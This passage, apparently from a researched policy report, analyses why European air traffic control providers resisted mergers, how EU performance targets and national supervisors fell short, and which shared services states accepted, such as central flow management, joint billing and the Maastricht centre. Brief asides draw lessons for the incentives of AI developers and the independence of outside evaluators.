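Each party can refuse a deal, so the deal has to leave every party at least as well off as refusing would, after counting any transfers. Economists call this a participation condition. A transfer is a payment from one party to another, and it counts as negative for the party that pays.

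Suppose two providers, A and B, could save 100 by merging and would split the saving equally. A would lose 20, perhaps because it would have to retrain staff. B would lose 70 because its control centre would close.

| | A | B | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the saving | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Own loss | −20 | −70 | −90 |
| Result without a transfer | +30 | −20 | +10 |
| Result if A pays B 25 | +5 | +5 | +10 |

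The merger is worth 10 overall, but B refuses because it would lose 20. A would gain 30, so any payment from A to B between 20 and 30 would make the merger acceptable to both.

The two sides could fail to agree on a payment for several reasons. B benefits from exaggerating its loss, and A from understating its gain. B also needs to trust that A will keep paying after B's control centre has closed and its controllers have left. And if B's government regards control of its airspace as something it cannot sell, B's loss is effectively unlimited rather than 70, so no payment will be enough.

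Adler and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to real providers, using 2011 data to model six national providers and five groups of airlines. In the model, providers set their charges, and airlines then choose the cheapest routes given fuel, congestion and charges. The researchers assumed that unions and governments would prevent any cut in staff or control centres, but that two merged providers could save 30 per cent of their fixed costs by buying equipment together. They set the merged provider's charge at the average of the two old ones, weighted by traffic.

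A merger between the Belgian and French providers raised their combined operating profit by 15 per cent, but a merger between the Dutch and German providers failed. The Dutch charge per kilometre was higher than the German charge, so the common rate cut the Dutch charge by about 14 per cent and raised the German charge by only 3 per cent. Airlines changed their routes in response. The merged provider lost more revenue than it saved, and would have needed to cut fixed costs by at least 40 per cent to break even.

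In the earlier example, A and B gained 10 together, so they could solve the problem by dividing that gain differently. The Dutch–German merger was harder to fix because the two providers lost money as a pair, so no payment between them could have made both better off. They would have needed outside money or permission to keep charging different rates.

The results depend heavily on the assumption about savings. The researchers had little evidence of what real mergers would save, since hardly any had taken place, and they ruled out savings on staff. They also treated providers as profit-seeking businesses, although most are public bodies. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the model shows that a merger can be a bad deal for the providers even when it makes them more efficient.

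The benefits of a merger also depend on which providers merge. A later paper, *Competition in Congested Service Networks* (Adler, Hanany and Proost, 2020), distinguished between providers that serve the same flight one after another and providers whose airspace offers alternative routes. In its model, merging providers on alternative routes did little for efficiency, but merging a provider that airlines could not avoid with one that faced competition could reduce charges and improve traffic flow. States chose their partners in functional airspace blocks largely by geography and politics, so some blocks may have had less to gain from a merger than others.

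Some forms of cooperation are easier to make worthwhile for every participant. In 2012 Lufthansa and the control centres at Maastricht, in the Netherlands, and Karlsruhe, in Germany, introduced 298 new direct routes. Lufthansa, the largest user of that airspace, saved fuel, and other airlines could fly the same routes. Neither centre had to close or give up its airspace, so nobody needed much compensation.

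### When airlines receive the savings

Unlike the providers in the example of A and B, real providers did not keep what they saved for most of the history of European air traffic control. Until 2012 they generally charged airlines whatever the service cost, an arrangement known as full cost recovery. If a provider cut its costs, it had to lower its charges.

Under full cost recovery, the whole saving of 100 goes to the airlines, so A loses 20 and B loses 70. The merger is still worth 10 overall, but neither provider now has a financial reason to agree to it. The airlines would have to hand back at least 90 of their 100 to cover the providers' losses.

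Full cost recovery also meant that a provider lost little money by staying as it was. When traffic fell short of expectations, the provider could raise its unit rate in later years, so airlines paid for control centres that were too large or too empty. Since 2012 providers have been able to keep some savings for a fixed period of a few years. This rewards changes that save money quickly, but a merger costs money at the start and may not pay off within that period.

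The same mismatch slows new technology, because providers pay for the equipment while airlines receive much of the benefit. Adler and colleagues modelled a first package of upgrades that EU law requires. It reduced airlines' costs by 1.3 per cent and benefited five of the six providers, but it cut the Spanish provider's small profit by 78 per cent. When the researchers let providers raise their charges by 10 per cent, which transferred money from the airlines to the providers, all the providers and airlines gained.

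Airlines do not all have the same interest in financing mergers. In the Belgian–French merger, a common rate made French airspace slightly more expensive, and most of the airlines were worse off. Adler and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the industry did not push harder for the Single European Sky.

From 2013, EU law let a provider pass restructuring costs on to airlines through its charges if it demonstrated a net benefit to airspace users and the Commission approved. According to the auditors, no provider had done so by 2017. This suggests that lack of money was not the only obstacle, but it is not conclusive, because the rule covered the cost of reorganising but not the loss of authority, and providers may have doubted that they could prove a benefit in advance.

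AI developers considering joint evaluations would face a similar calculation. If a shared test reveals a dangerous fault in a model, its developer may have to delay the release and lose customers, while the public and other developers get much of the benefit. We can't estimate the size of those gains and losses from the European case, but it suggests that a plan's total benefit is a poor guide to whether it will be adopted, and that its designers should work out what the company with the most to lose would get in return.

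### Scharpf's joint-decision trap

The participation condition explains why a government might refuse a merger, but not why the EU did not overrule the governments that refused. To explain that, political scientists can draw on a theory that predates the Single European Sky.

In *The Joint-Decision Trap*, the German political scientist Scharpf (1988) wanted to explain why European integration had produced "frustration without disintegration and resilience without progress". Member states were unhappy with many common policies, particularly on agriculture, but neither abandoned them nor replaced them with better ones. He had seen the same pattern in West Germany, where the federal and regional governments jointly planned and paid for university buildings, regional industry and farm improvements.

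The trap arises when national governments take part directly in the central decisions and those decisions, in practice, need everyone's agreement. Each government can then block a change that would harm it, even if the change would benefit the group. Scharpf thought that governments could still reach good decisions if they treated the matter as a common problem. More often they bargained, with each defending its own share. In the example, A and B would argue over who gets the 10 and might lose the whole deal.

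Scharpf also explained why governments stay trapped in an arrangement that works badly. To each of them, it seems better than either alternative, giving more power to the centre or ending the cooperation.

The theory fits functional airspace blocks well. States could create a cross-border block only by mutual agreement, and the governments negotiating these agreements were also responsible for the national providers that a merger would have weakened. They accepted committees and joint plans, which required them to give up little, and avoided mergers. They stayed in the Single European Sky because they benefited from the common rules. The duty to form blocks lasted until 2024, long after it was clear that it was not producing mergers.

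The explanation that one government can block reform fits the rest of the Single European Sky less well. EU ministers can pass transport laws by a qualified majority, so a single government cannot block them. The committee that votes on targets for national providers also decides by qualified majority. In 2014, according to the auditors, the Commission had to accept a weaker cost-cutting target because it could not find a qualified majority for a stronger one. One state could not have caused that result alone, so a large group of governments must have been unwilling to support the stronger target.

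Majority voting would solve the problem if individual vetoes were its main cause. But if many governments own a provider and want to protect it, they can form a blocking group under majority voting too. The evidence from 2014 suggests that changing the voting rules would not have been enough, and that reformers also needed to change what governments stood to lose. *Fritz W. Scharpf, “The Joint-Decision Trap”*, a chapter on Scharpf's theory, also finds limits to the theory's use in EU politics generally, concluding that it offers important insights into European decision-making, "but by no means all of its aspects".

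### Slow traffic growth and untested goals

A rival explanation is that Europe no longer needed to merge its control centres because traffic grew much less than expected. The planning documents assumed growth of 5 to 7 per cent a year, which would have more than doubled the number of flights between 2000 and 2016, and might almost have tripled it. Actual growth was about 1 per cent a year, which increased the number of flights by only about 17 per cent.

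The Commission told the auditors that when it announced its main goals in 2005, the forecast was 3 to 4 per cent. That was still around three times too high, partly because airlines used larger aircraft and filled more seats, so passenger numbers could rise faster than flights.

Slow traffic growth damaged the programme's results on cost. Unit rates fell by 22 per cent in real terms between 2004 and 2016, but most of that fall came before 2008, when traffic was growing strongly and the EU had not yet set any cost targets. The same effect appeared after the pandemic, when traffic rose by 11 per cent in 2023 and costs per flight-hour fell by 7 per cent, although European providers had not merged.

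Traffic growth might also have made mergers easier to accept, because a provider with more work can reassign staff it might otherwise have to dismiss. With less congestion after 2008, airlines became more concerned about price than capacity, so governments were under less pressure to redesign the airspace.

Low traffic does not explain why the control centres stayed separate once congestion returned. Flight hours in the Single European Sky area rose by 19 per cent between 2011 and 2019. Delays increased from 2013 onwards, mainly because control centres lacked capacity, and FAA and Eurocontrol describe 2018 and 2019 as particularly bad years. If low traffic had been the main reason for keeping centres separate, governments should have become more willing to merge them during those years. Instead, the Commission proposed in 2020 to drop the duty to form functional airspace blocks.

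Another explanation is that the goals themselves were poor. Besides tripling capacity and halving costs, the 2005 list included improving safety tenfold and cutting the effect on the environment by 10 per cent. The auditors found that no in-depth analysis supported these figures, and the Commission answered that they were aspirations. In an impact assessment, the European Commission (2013) accepted that Europe would not halve costs by 2020 and blamed inefficient providers, weak enforcement and fragmentation.

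Fragmentation accounted for at most a fifth of costs, so Europe could have merged its control centres and still missed the cost goal by a wide margin. Bad goals can therefore explain why the programme looks like such a failure, but not why states made so little progress towards mergers that would have brought smaller benefits than the goals promised.

The lack of a practical design is a better criticism. The Commission admitted to the auditors that the idea of a single sky had never become a plan for how many control centres Europe should have. Without a plan, a government could not tell whether its centre would grow, shrink or close, so it could not judge what it would gain or lose by agreeing. But ministers had refused to let the Commission draw up the control areas, so the design was missing partly because governments were reluctant to merge their services.

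## Why targets and national supervisors did not close the gap

The EU could not make governments merge their control centres, but it could press each national provider to improve. Since 2012 its performance scheme has set binding targets for fixed periods, currently five years. The scheme has made providers easier to compare and encouraged them to look for savings. But the governments behind the providers help decide how strict the targets are, and some supervisory authorities have depended on the providers they oversee.

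### How the EU agrees on targets

The scheme's capacity target limits en-route delay, and its environmental target limits how much longer routes can be than the shortest path. The cost target limits planned spending per service unit, a measure of traffic equal to a flight's distance factor times its weight factor.

For each period, the procedure has three steps:

1. **EU-wide targets.** An expert body, now the Performance Review Board, recommends targets. The Commission consults airlines, providers and others, then puts a proposal to the committee of member states.
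2. **Local plans.** Each state, alone or with the other members of its functional airspace block, submits a plan with its own targets. The supervisory authorities draft these plans.
3. **Review.** The expert body assesses each plan, and the Commission decides whether its targets are consistent with the EU-wide ones. If they are not, the states have to revise the plan.

The committee can block or postpone the EU-wide targets and gives opinions on measures to correct an inadequate plan. The European Court of Auditors concluded that the Commission could not impose targets and that the plans were less ambitious as a result.

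The negotiations over cost targets for 2015–2019 are an example. In September 2013 the expert body recommended cutting the planned cost per service unit by 4.6 per cent a year, and the Commission asked for 4.9 per cent. Governments replied that further cuts would be difficult and would affect capacity. The Commission then offered a choice between a cut of 4.6 per cent a year with traffic growing by 2.6 per cent and a cut of 3.3 per cent a year with traffic growing by 1.2 per cent. In 2014 it had to accept the smaller cut as the target.

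Under both offers, total spending would fall by about 2.1 per cent a year (1.026 × 0.954 and 1.012 × 0.967 both come to about 0.979). The offers differed in their traffic forecasts, and therefore in the price per flight that airlines would start from.

Approving the local plans took longer. FABEC submitted its plan in June 2014. The Commission rejected the capacity and cost targets in March 2015, and the states sent a second version that July. In 2016 the committee gave no opinion on corrective measures, and neither did the appeal committee, to which the Commission can take a disputed proposal. The Commission accepted the remaining targets only after a third version, in early 2017, two years into the five-year period.

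By the time of the 2017 audit, setting this round of targets across the EU had taken almost four years, and the BlueMed block still had no capacity targets. The Commission blamed the committee procedure and told the auditors that a regulator needed more freedom to decide.

### How a target becomes a price

The cost target applies to what EU law calls the determined unit cost, which is a planned figure:

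*planned unit cost = planned costs ÷ forecast service units*

The Netherlands planned to spend €314 million in 2025 and expected 3.07 million service units, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2026/865* (2026). This gives a planned unit cost of about €102. Staff account for about 60 per cent of planned costs across the area the scheme covers.

Once the Commission has approved the plan, a provider that spends less than planned keeps the difference, and one that spends more generally bears the loss. There are exceptions for costs outside its control, such as changes in pension or tax law. The unit rate that airlines pay also includes several adjustments:

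*unit rate = (planned costs + adjustments) ÷ forecast service units*

The adjustments cover inflation, rewards or penalties for performance, and differences between actual and forecast traffic. Suppose a provider plans to spend €100 million and expects one million service units, so it charges €100 for each. If it handles only 950,000, it collects €95 million and is €5 million short. EU rules let it recover part of the shortfall from airlines later. If that part is €3 million, and its costs and forecast stay the same, its unit rate rises to €103 in the year of the correction. If traffic exceeds the forecast, the provider has to return part of the extra income through a later adjustment.

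Providers and airlines therefore share the risk of a bad forecast. This protects providers, which have high fixed costs, from a sudden fall in traffic, but it also means that prices can rise even as providers become more efficient. In 2024 the average actual cost per service unit fell by 7 per cent to €46.62, below the EU target of €49.48, according to *New EU report highlights need for greater investment*, published by CANSO, the providers' trade body. Yet Eurocontrol's *European Aviation Overview* (2025) reports that unit rates in November 2025 were 11 per cent higher than a year earlier. Eurocontrol's *Performance Review Report (PRR) 2024* attributes the 2025 rise mainly to inflation and to pandemic losses that providers were still recovering from airlines.

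### Results up to 2016

The Commission wanted planned unit costs to fall by 3.5 per cent a year from 2012 to 2014 and by 3.3 per cent a year after that. This would have added up to a cut of about 16 per cent by 2016, but the unit rates that airlines paid fell by 4 per cent. The auditors attributed the gap mainly to lower traffic than forecast.

The Commission answered that providers had met the cost targets, because those targets applied to planned costs and not to unit rates. It is right about the legal target, but airlines pay the unit rate, so providers could meet the targets without airlines paying much less.

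Airlines also paid towards investments that providers had not made, because the planned costs they were charged for included depreciation and financing for equipment such as new computer systems. Between 2012 and 2015 providers invested about €1 billion less than they had planned. Airlines lost only part of that sum, since they pay for equipment gradually, but the rules provided no refund if a provider never made the investment. The Commission acknowledged the problem and said it was working on a solution, but the problem may persist. A French Sénat report on the 2026 budget found that France's provider was investing less than it had promised the Commission and the airlines.

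Delay exceeded the EU target even at its record low in 2013, and then it grew. The local causes included higher traffic than expected in Spain and, in France, a new operating system in some control centres as well as strikes.

Even a provider that met its target might not have made much difference to passengers. In 2016 flights were on average 11.3 minutes late. Eurocontrol could trace 6.2 minutes of this to an original cause, and the rest was knock-on delay from earlier flights. Airlines caused 51 per cent of the traceable delay and air traffic flow management 28 per cent, or about 1.7 minutes. The target also measured only how well a provider coped with busy periods, so a control centre with too many controllers on duty at night could meet it comfortably.

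### Supervisors that depended on providers

A supervisory authority is supposed to check a provider's figures before they become charges. EU law required the two to be separate at least in function, but the auditors found that this separation was weak in three of the five countries they visited:

- **France.** The supervisory authority and the provider reported to the same director general. They also shared a budget, which came mainly from the charges that the authority was supposed to oversee.
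- **Spain.** The authority was not completely separate from the provider in the chain of command.
- **Hungary.** National law gave the provider the job of establishing the costs on which charges rested, and the authority lacked the resources to oversee it.

But independence would not have been enough. None of the five countries regularly inspected whether providers charged only for permitted costs or spent the money efficiently. The EU's expert body did not check whether costs were permitted either, and the Commission considered this mainly a task for the national authorities. As a result, airlines paid charges that nobody had examined in enough detail.

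One risk was that a provider could move costs from the charge for using its airports to the charge for crossing its airspace, known as the en-route charge, so that airlines flying over a country would subsidise those landing there. The Netherlands, for example, is reducing the distance between aircraft approaching Schiphol, Amsterdam's main airport, so that its runways can handle more flights. It has assigned 68 per cent of the project's costs for 2025–2029 to en-route charges. There may be a good reason for this, but an airline that only flies over the country could reasonably ask an independent authority to check.

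The effect of weak supervision on delays is harder to judge. Hungary had one of the weakest supervisory arrangements the auditors described, yet its delays were very low at the time because it had spare capacity. France had severe delays and a supervisor that was not independent, but it also had strikes and ageing technology. The evidence is stronger on charges, because supervisors were supposed to check providers' figures and the auditors could see that they often had not.

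An outside evaluator of AI models could be in a similar position if the developer paid for its work and decided what it could see. This is an inference from a different industry, but the French and Hungarian cases suggest asking where an evaluator's budget comes from and whether it can obtain evidence that the developer has not selected.

### What the scheme improved

Everyone involved told the auditors that the scheme had brought two benefits. Providers had become used to setting targets, measuring their results and looking for savings, which some had not done before. The scheme had also given airlines and governments regular information on costs and performance, and required providers to consult them.

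Eurocontrol's Performance Review Commission had been publishing comparisons since 1998, and the EU adopted much of its method. The EU scheme also attached money and legal duties to the figures, which gave providers a stronger reason to take them seriously.

The data also let outsiders criticise a provider in specific terms. The French Sénat's June 2026 report, *Performance du contrôle aérien*, cites Eurocontrol figures showing that French controllers handled an average of 0.81 flights per hour in 2024, compared with a European average of 0.98. An hour of a French controller's work cost €141, compared with €153 across Europe. A pay cut would therefore not address the main problem, which is low productivity.

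### The targets for 2025 to 2029

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2024/1688* (2024) sets the current EU-wide targets. It allows an average en-route delay of 0.9 minutes per flight in 2025, 0.7 in 2026 and 0.6 in 2027. The limit returns to 0.5 minutes in 2028, a level Europe failed to reach in the scheme's first years.

The planned unit cost has to fall by 1.2 per cent a year. But the Commission expects service units to grow by 14 per cent between 2024 and 2029, so providers' total costs could rise by nearly 8 per cent after inflation and still meet the target. The Commission intended this increase to pay for better technology and for recruiting and training controllers.

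The committee of member states gave a negative opinion on these targets. The Commission took them to the appeal committee, which gave no opinion. The Commission then adopted them on 12 June 2024, less than two weeks after the deadline. Governments can therefore delay EU-wide targets but cannot always stop them. But local plans still have to turn those targets into limits for each provider, and the old difficulties remain at that stage.

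The European Commission (2025) accepted Austria's targets in May 2025, but FABEC's plan took longer. The six FABEC states submitted a joint plan in October 2024, and the Commission found that the cost targets for Belgium and Luxembourg, Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland were too weak. The states revised the plan in August 2025. On 27 March 2026, almost 15 months into the period, the Commission opened separate detailed examinations of the Dutch and Swiss targets.

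The Dutch case shows why these disputes are hard to settle. Under the Dutch plan, the unit cost would rise by 0.3 per cent a year instead of falling by 1.2 per cent, and it started 9 per cent above the average for comparable countries. The total cost would exceed what the EU-wide trend allows by about €77 million over five years.

The Netherlands gives several explanations. It says the war in Ukraine has reduced its traffic by 8.4 per cent, because flights now take other routes. It estimates that handling the traffic peaks at Schiphol costs an extra €40 million a year. It also plans to spend €88 million on training controllers for its Amsterdam centre, but because many controllers will retire, the number working on en-route traffic should rise only from 82 to 85.

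Any of these could be a valid reason for higher costs, or an excuse for an inefficient provider. The Performance Review Board could not verify the Schiphol estimate from the information it had, and the Commission could not yet tell whether the war explained the lost traffic. The provider and its government know far more about their costs than the reviewers do, and a more independent board would still need that information.

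The Commission appointed a new Performance Review Board on 12 September 2025 (European Commission, *New Performance Review Board appointed*, 2025). Its chair, Koen Milis, ran Belgium's civil aviation authority from 2020 to 2025 (Performance Review Board, *PRB Members*). Members serve for five years. The 2024 law makes the board independent, but its role is advisory. It can tell the Commission that a plan is too weak but cannot change the plan.

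Airlines and providers also disagree about what the targets should reward. Delays in 2024 cost airlines about €2.8 billion, far more than they saved from pressure on unit costs, according to Eurocontrol. CANSO wants looser cost targets so that providers can invest in capacity. Its members would benefit from higher charges, but the cost of delays supports its argument that holding charges down can cost airlines more than it saves them. The French experience suggests that higher spending alone is not enough.

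### Delays in 2025 and 2026

En-route delay averaged 2.13 minutes per flight in 2024, the highest in decades. It fell to 1.7 minutes in 2025, still almost twice the target of 0.9, according to Eurocontrol's *European Aviation Overview* (2026).

The summer figures give a better idea of the causes. The table uses data from Eurocontrol's *Special #FlashBriefing* (2025) and includes delays at airports as well as en route.

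| Minutes of delay per flight, June–August | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 2.2 | 1.4 | −0.8 |
| Capacity shortages known in advance | 1.9 | 1.4 | −0.5 |
| Fewer staff than planned on the day | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| All causes | 5.4 | 3.9 | −1.5 |

Traffic grew by 3 per cent, so lower traffic cannot explain the improvement. About half of it came from a fall in weather-related delay. Some of that fall was due to better management, as Eurocontrol estimates that new procedures for steering flights around storms saved at least 720,000 minutes, or about 0.2 minutes per flight. The other half came from fewer shortages of capacity and staff, which targets are most likely to influence. But Eurocontrol credits planning and coordination across the network, and nobody has measured how much the targets contributed.

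In summer 2026 en-route delay fell again, from 3.1 to 2.6 minutes per flight. Shortages of capacity and staff caused 49 per cent of the remaining delay, storms 43 per cent and strikes 1 per cent, according to Fink's *Eurocontrol meldet Rekordsommer mit weniger Verspätungen* (2026). The shortages thus caused about 1.3 minutes of delay per flight. Summer is the busiest season, so this figure is not directly comparable with the annual target of 0.7 minutes, but better weather alone would not have solved the problem.

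Delays can change sharply while targets and staffing stay the same. Eurocontrol's *Flash Briefing* (2026) reports an average en-route delay of 2.7 minutes per flight in the week to 5 July 2026. Two weeks later the average was 3.8 minutes, and weather caused 55 per cent of the delay, according to Eurocontrol's *European Aviation Overview 2026* (2026). War in the Middle East also forced about 1,150 flights a day to change route that summer, which reduced traffic in Hungary and Romania and increased it in Greece and Croatia, according to Caribbean News Digital's *Europa registra su verano más intenso en tráfico aéreo* (2026). A provider could therefore miss or meet its target partly because of a war outside Europe.

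Strikes affect delays most on particular days. In summer 2025, delays exceeded 300,000 minutes only on 3 July, during industrial action in France.

### The French Senate's warning

France's provider caused 6.6 million minutes of air traffic control delay in 2025, 36 per cent of Europe's total. This was 60 per cent more than in 2019 and cost airlines €800 million. French performance worsened by 36 per cent that year while it improved elsewhere in Europe. The French Senate concluded that traffic could not explain why France did worse than its neighbours, although poor forecasts had contributed.

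According to the report, the causes are a shortage of controllers, rigid working arrangements and old technology. The modernisation programme, 4-Flight, is more than ten years late. French controllers work in teams, which makes it harder to match staffing to traffic than under the more individual schedules common elsewhere. A labour agreement for 2023–2027 pays them to be more flexible. It has so far cost about €130 million a year instead of the expected €100 million. The provider says the agreement has raised productivity by 7 per cent, but it could not give the senators a precise evaluation of the individual measures.

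France's provider is the only one in Europe that is still a government department. Airlines pay for its work, and in 2025 en-route charges brought in €100 million more than expected. Yet the general budget cuts that France imposed on its ministries also applied to the provider's staff and spending. This probably weakens the performance scheme, because a provider that wants to hire controllers to meet its delay target, and has the income to pay them, may still need permission from a finance ministry with other priorities.

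The same directorate-general also remains the aviation regulator and safety overseer, according to the French government's own budget paper, DGAC's *Contrôle et exploitation aériens*. The auditors criticised this overlap in 2017.

French performance improved by 40 per cent in the first five months of 2026, though the Sénat cautioned that summer is the real test. Eurocontrol expects the average delay caused by the French provider to approach four minutes per flight by 2030 if nothing changes. It thinks France would by then be unable to handle all its traffic and airlines would have to cancel some flights.

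The Sénat recommends hiring about 60 additional controllers a year from 2027, roughly 20 of them already trained in other European countries. The other 40 would train in France, where the course takes about five years, compared with three elsewhere. The first of them would qualify around 2032, but 30 per cent of today's controllers will retire between 2029 and 2035.

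## Shared services that European states did accept

A European body decides when aircraft bound for crowded French airspace may take off, although none can make France hire controllers. The governments that protected their control centres have accepted this and several other shared services. In most cases they handed over a limited task and kept control of staffing, spending and the centres.

### How the Network Manager assigns take-off times

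Cappellazzo's *EUROCONTROL as Network Manager* reports that European transport ministers decided in 1988 to create a central flow management unit, after a decade of rising traffic and heavy delays. The unit replaced regional offices that had each restricted traffic separately, and flow management is now the best-known part of the Network Manager's job. The network covers 44 states and 68 control centres.

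If airlines plan more flights through a sector in an hour than the national provider has declared it can accept, the control centre and the Network Manager agree on a restriction. Under *Commission Regulation (EU) No 255/2010* (2010), flights then queue in the order in which they planned to enter the restricted airspace, so a large airline gets no priority over a small one.

A computer spaces the entries evenly and converts each flight's wait into a later take-off:

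*interval between entries = 60 minutes ÷ permitted flights per hour*

*delay = assigned entry time − planned entry time*

*new take-off time = planned take-off time + delay*

Suppose a sector can accept 30 flights in an hour, or one every two minutes, but 36 plan to enter it, one every 1 minute 40 seconds. The first flight has no delay. Each later flight waits 20 seconds longer than the one before, so the last waits almost 12 minutes. The total delay is 210 minutes, although demand was only 20 per cent above the limit.

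A take-off time is harder to calculate when a flight crosses several restricted sectors. The longest wait normally determines the time, which can change the flight's place in the other queues. Ruiz, Kadour and Choroba (2019), researchers at Eurocontrol, attribute this problem to control centres applying restrictions locally without coordinating them smoothly. A queue that works well for one sector can therefore add delay elsewhere.

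### Why the take-off time binds

The assigned take-off time is called a departure slot. According to the Dutch national provider, LVNL (2024), the aircraft may take off from five minutes before this time to ten minutes after it, and the airline learns the time no more than two hours before the aircraft is due to leave its stand.

An airline cannot ignore its departure slot, because controllers at the departure airport must treat it as part of the flight's clearance. If the flight cannot meet the slot and the airline has no new departure time, the Network Manager suspends the flight plan and the controllers must refuse permission to take off. Governments must also set penalties for breaking the rules. If 80 per cent or fewer of an airport's restricted flights keep to their slots in a year, its controllers must report what they are doing about it.

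The Network Manager's decisions take little work to enforce. Every pilot already needed permission to take off, and national controllers apply the decisions as part of their ordinary work, so the Network Manager did not have to send inspectors to airports or create a new sanction.

The Network Manager has less power over the providers that cause the delays. It cannot decide how many flights a control centre accepts, and it cannot stop a strike. The *ATFCM Operations Manual* (Pierre, 2025), the Network Manager's handbook, has separate procedures for industrial action in France, Greece and Italy.

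If performance falls short, the Network Manager can propose remedies to the Network Management Board, which steers its work. Once the board approves them, the providers concerned must carry them out or tell the board why they have not, according to *Regulation 2019/123 Implementation of ATM network functions*, an entry in the online aviation safety library SKYbrary. A provider can therefore decline, even if its reason is weak.

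Governments accepted stricter rules for scarce technical resources. The Network Manager coordinates radio frequencies and the codes that identify aircraft on radar, and organisations that take part in the decisions must implement the results. Britain kept this duty in its law after leaving the EU, as the CAA's *Article 12 Results of the coordinated decision-making process* shows. Two neighbours using the same frequency could interfere with each other's air traffic control radio, so a common list of frequencies protects both.

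States and the aviation industry also kept influence over the Network Manager. The Commission appoints the board's chair and members, but under the original 2011 rules neither the Commission nor Eurocontrol had a vote on the board, according to SKYbrary's *Regulation 677/2011 Detailed Rules for the Implementation of ATM Network Functions*. The Commission also appoints the Network Manager for a fixed term, so Eurocontrol does not hold the job permanently.

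### How much delay the Network Manager prevents

Eurocontrol's procedures for steering flights around storms, which date from summer 2025, also cover capacity shortages. They include moving some flights to other routes or altitudes before a sector becomes overloaded. Eurocontrol estimates that the procedures avoided about 3.1 million minutes of en-route delay between May and August 2026, saving around €400 million, according to EconoTimes' *Air Traffic Flow Management Could Become a Mandatory Supporting Service* (2026).

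By 2 August, procedures applied to just over 7,350 flights had saved a total of 2.02 million minutes, according to EUROCONTROL (2026). That is about 275 minutes per flight, which may be possible because removing one flight from a queue can save time for every flight behind it. If a sector accepts one flight every two minutes, each of those flights can move forward by two minutes, so saving 275 minutes would require a queue of about 137 flights. A queue that long could build up over four or five hours.

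The estimate therefore depends on how Eurocontrol models a day without the procedures, including how long queues would have lasted and what controllers and airlines would have done. Eurocontrol is also assessing its own work. En-route delay from June to August fell by roughly 1.4 million minutes compared with 2025, less than half the claimed saving. This does not disprove the claim, because traffic grew and the weather could have caused more delay without the procedures, but it shows how much the figure depends on what it is compared with.

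The estimated saving of €400 million is even less certain. Eurocontrol calculated it by multiplying the minutes saved by an average cost of €130 each, so it does not subtract the cost of the extra fuel that flights burn on longer routes. Cutting a minute from a short delay also probably saves an airline less than cutting a minute from a long one.

EUROCONTROL's *Network Operations Report April 2026* (2026) gives a smaller estimate for a quieter month. It estimates that direct action by the Network Manager's operations centre cut en-route delay by 13.5 per cent. This is also a self-estimate, but it is plausible for a body that can rearrange flights and cannot add controllers.

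The Network Manager also checks whether control centres deliver the capacity they promised for the summer. In early August 2026, 59 of the 68 were doing so without difficulty. Another seven were keeping their commitments despite bad weather or the effects of the Middle East conflict, and two were falling short. France, Spain and Greece had caused 61 per cent of the year's en-route delay. Publishing these figures puts some pressure on governments, although the French delays suggest the pressure is limited.

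Route design shows a similar gap between a common plan and its use. The Network Manager works with states on a shared route plan for Europe. In four weeks of January and February 2026, improvements to the network could have saved 231,000 nautical miles of flying compared with a year earlier, according to EUROCONTROL's *European Route Network Improvement Plan (ERNIP) Implementation Monitoring* (2026). But the routes airlines planned were 547,000 nautical miles longer in total. Closed airspace, route restrictions and airlines' own choices can all keep flights off the shortest path.

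Other countries nevertheless consider central flow management worthwhile. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, is consulting governments on a proposal to require it worldwide from November 2030.

### Why one bill was easy to accept

Eurocontrol began collecting route charges for its members in 1971, long before the Single European Sky. The present system is based on a separate treaty, signed in 1981, that countries outside Eurocontrol can also join.

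States gave up little more than invoicing, since each kept its own unit rate and income. They still decide what their services cost, within the limits of the EU's performance scheme.

The EU's Court of Justice examined this division of authority in 1994, after a German airline, SAT, refused to pay Eurocontrol's charges and accused it of abusing a monopoly. The Court held that Eurocontrol was exercising public powers rather than running a business. It noted that Eurocontrol collected the charges on the states' behalf and had no real influence over their amount.

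In terms of the participation condition, each state loses almost nothing by sharing a billing service. It avoids the expense of billing hundreds of foreign airlines and gains a collector that can pursue debts across Europe. Common charging zones would have used much the same billing system, but they would also have put each state's income at risk.

### Control without borders at Maastricht

The Maastricht centre is a much larger concession, because its staff do the core work of a national provider. They keep aircraft apart above 24,500 feet for four states. Eurocontrol describes the centre as Europe's only provider that is both cross-border and civil-military.

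The Maastricht centre is what remains of a bigger plan. Eurocontrol's founders wanted the agency to control the upper airspace of all its members, but France and Britain kept control of theirs. The centre opened in 1972, and the four states it serves set out their present arrangement in a 1986 agreement. Eurocontrol also opened a centre at Karlsruhe in the 1970s, which Germany took over in the 1980s. In 1997 a group of Central European states agreed to build a joint centre in Vienna, but they abandoned the project before it controlled any traffic.

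The four states at Maastricht limited what they handed over. Their national providers still control the lower airspace, including airport approaches, and each state keeps its sovereignty and its own charging arrangements. The states approve the centre's budget together and recover their shares of the cost from airlines. The centre belongs to an international organisation in which all four have a say, so no government had to accept a neighbour's national provider as its controller.

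Maastricht handled 1.83 million flights in 2025 with an average delay of 0.28 minutes per flight, just inside its target of 0.31 (EUROCONTROL, 2026). EUROCONTROL's *Preparing European aviation for busy summer traffic 2026* (2026) gives a European average of 1.67 minutes, but that figure includes delay from every centre along a flight's route, whereas Maastricht's covers only the delay that Maastricht causes.

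Orban (2026) reports in *EUROCONTROL’s Maastricht centre more than halves summer air traffic delays* that delays at Maastricht between May and September 2026 were less than half those of a year earlier. The centre handled 842,259 flights, about as many as before, so a fall in traffic cannot explain the improvement. Over a slightly shorter summer period, en-route delay across Europe fell by about a sixth. Maastricht clearly did better than the network, but its delays were already low, so a few days without storms could change the percentage considerably.

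It is harder to show that the centre's results came from being cross-border. Its director, Peggy Devestel, attributed the 2025 results to planning, flexible operations, stable staffing and cooperation with neighbouring centres. A well-run national provider could have all of these. Maastricht plans to recruit more than 100 student controllers over the coming years, as the French Sénat wants France to do.

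The Maastricht centre's shared structure probably helps most with airspace design. In 2025 the centre introduced a new layout over the Netherlands and north-west Germany. Two separate providers would have had to negotiate the change, and either might have lost traffic and income as a result. Maastricht also straightened its boundary with the French centre at Reims, which shows that neighbours can make such changes without merging, but they have to agree on each one.

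### Who answered for the Überlingen collision

At Maastricht, a treaty sets out who controls the airspace, and Eurocontrol's founding convention makes the organisation liable for damage its negligence causes. Germany had no such treaty for the airspace over part of its south, where Skyguide, the Swiss national provider, handled traffic from its centre in Zurich.

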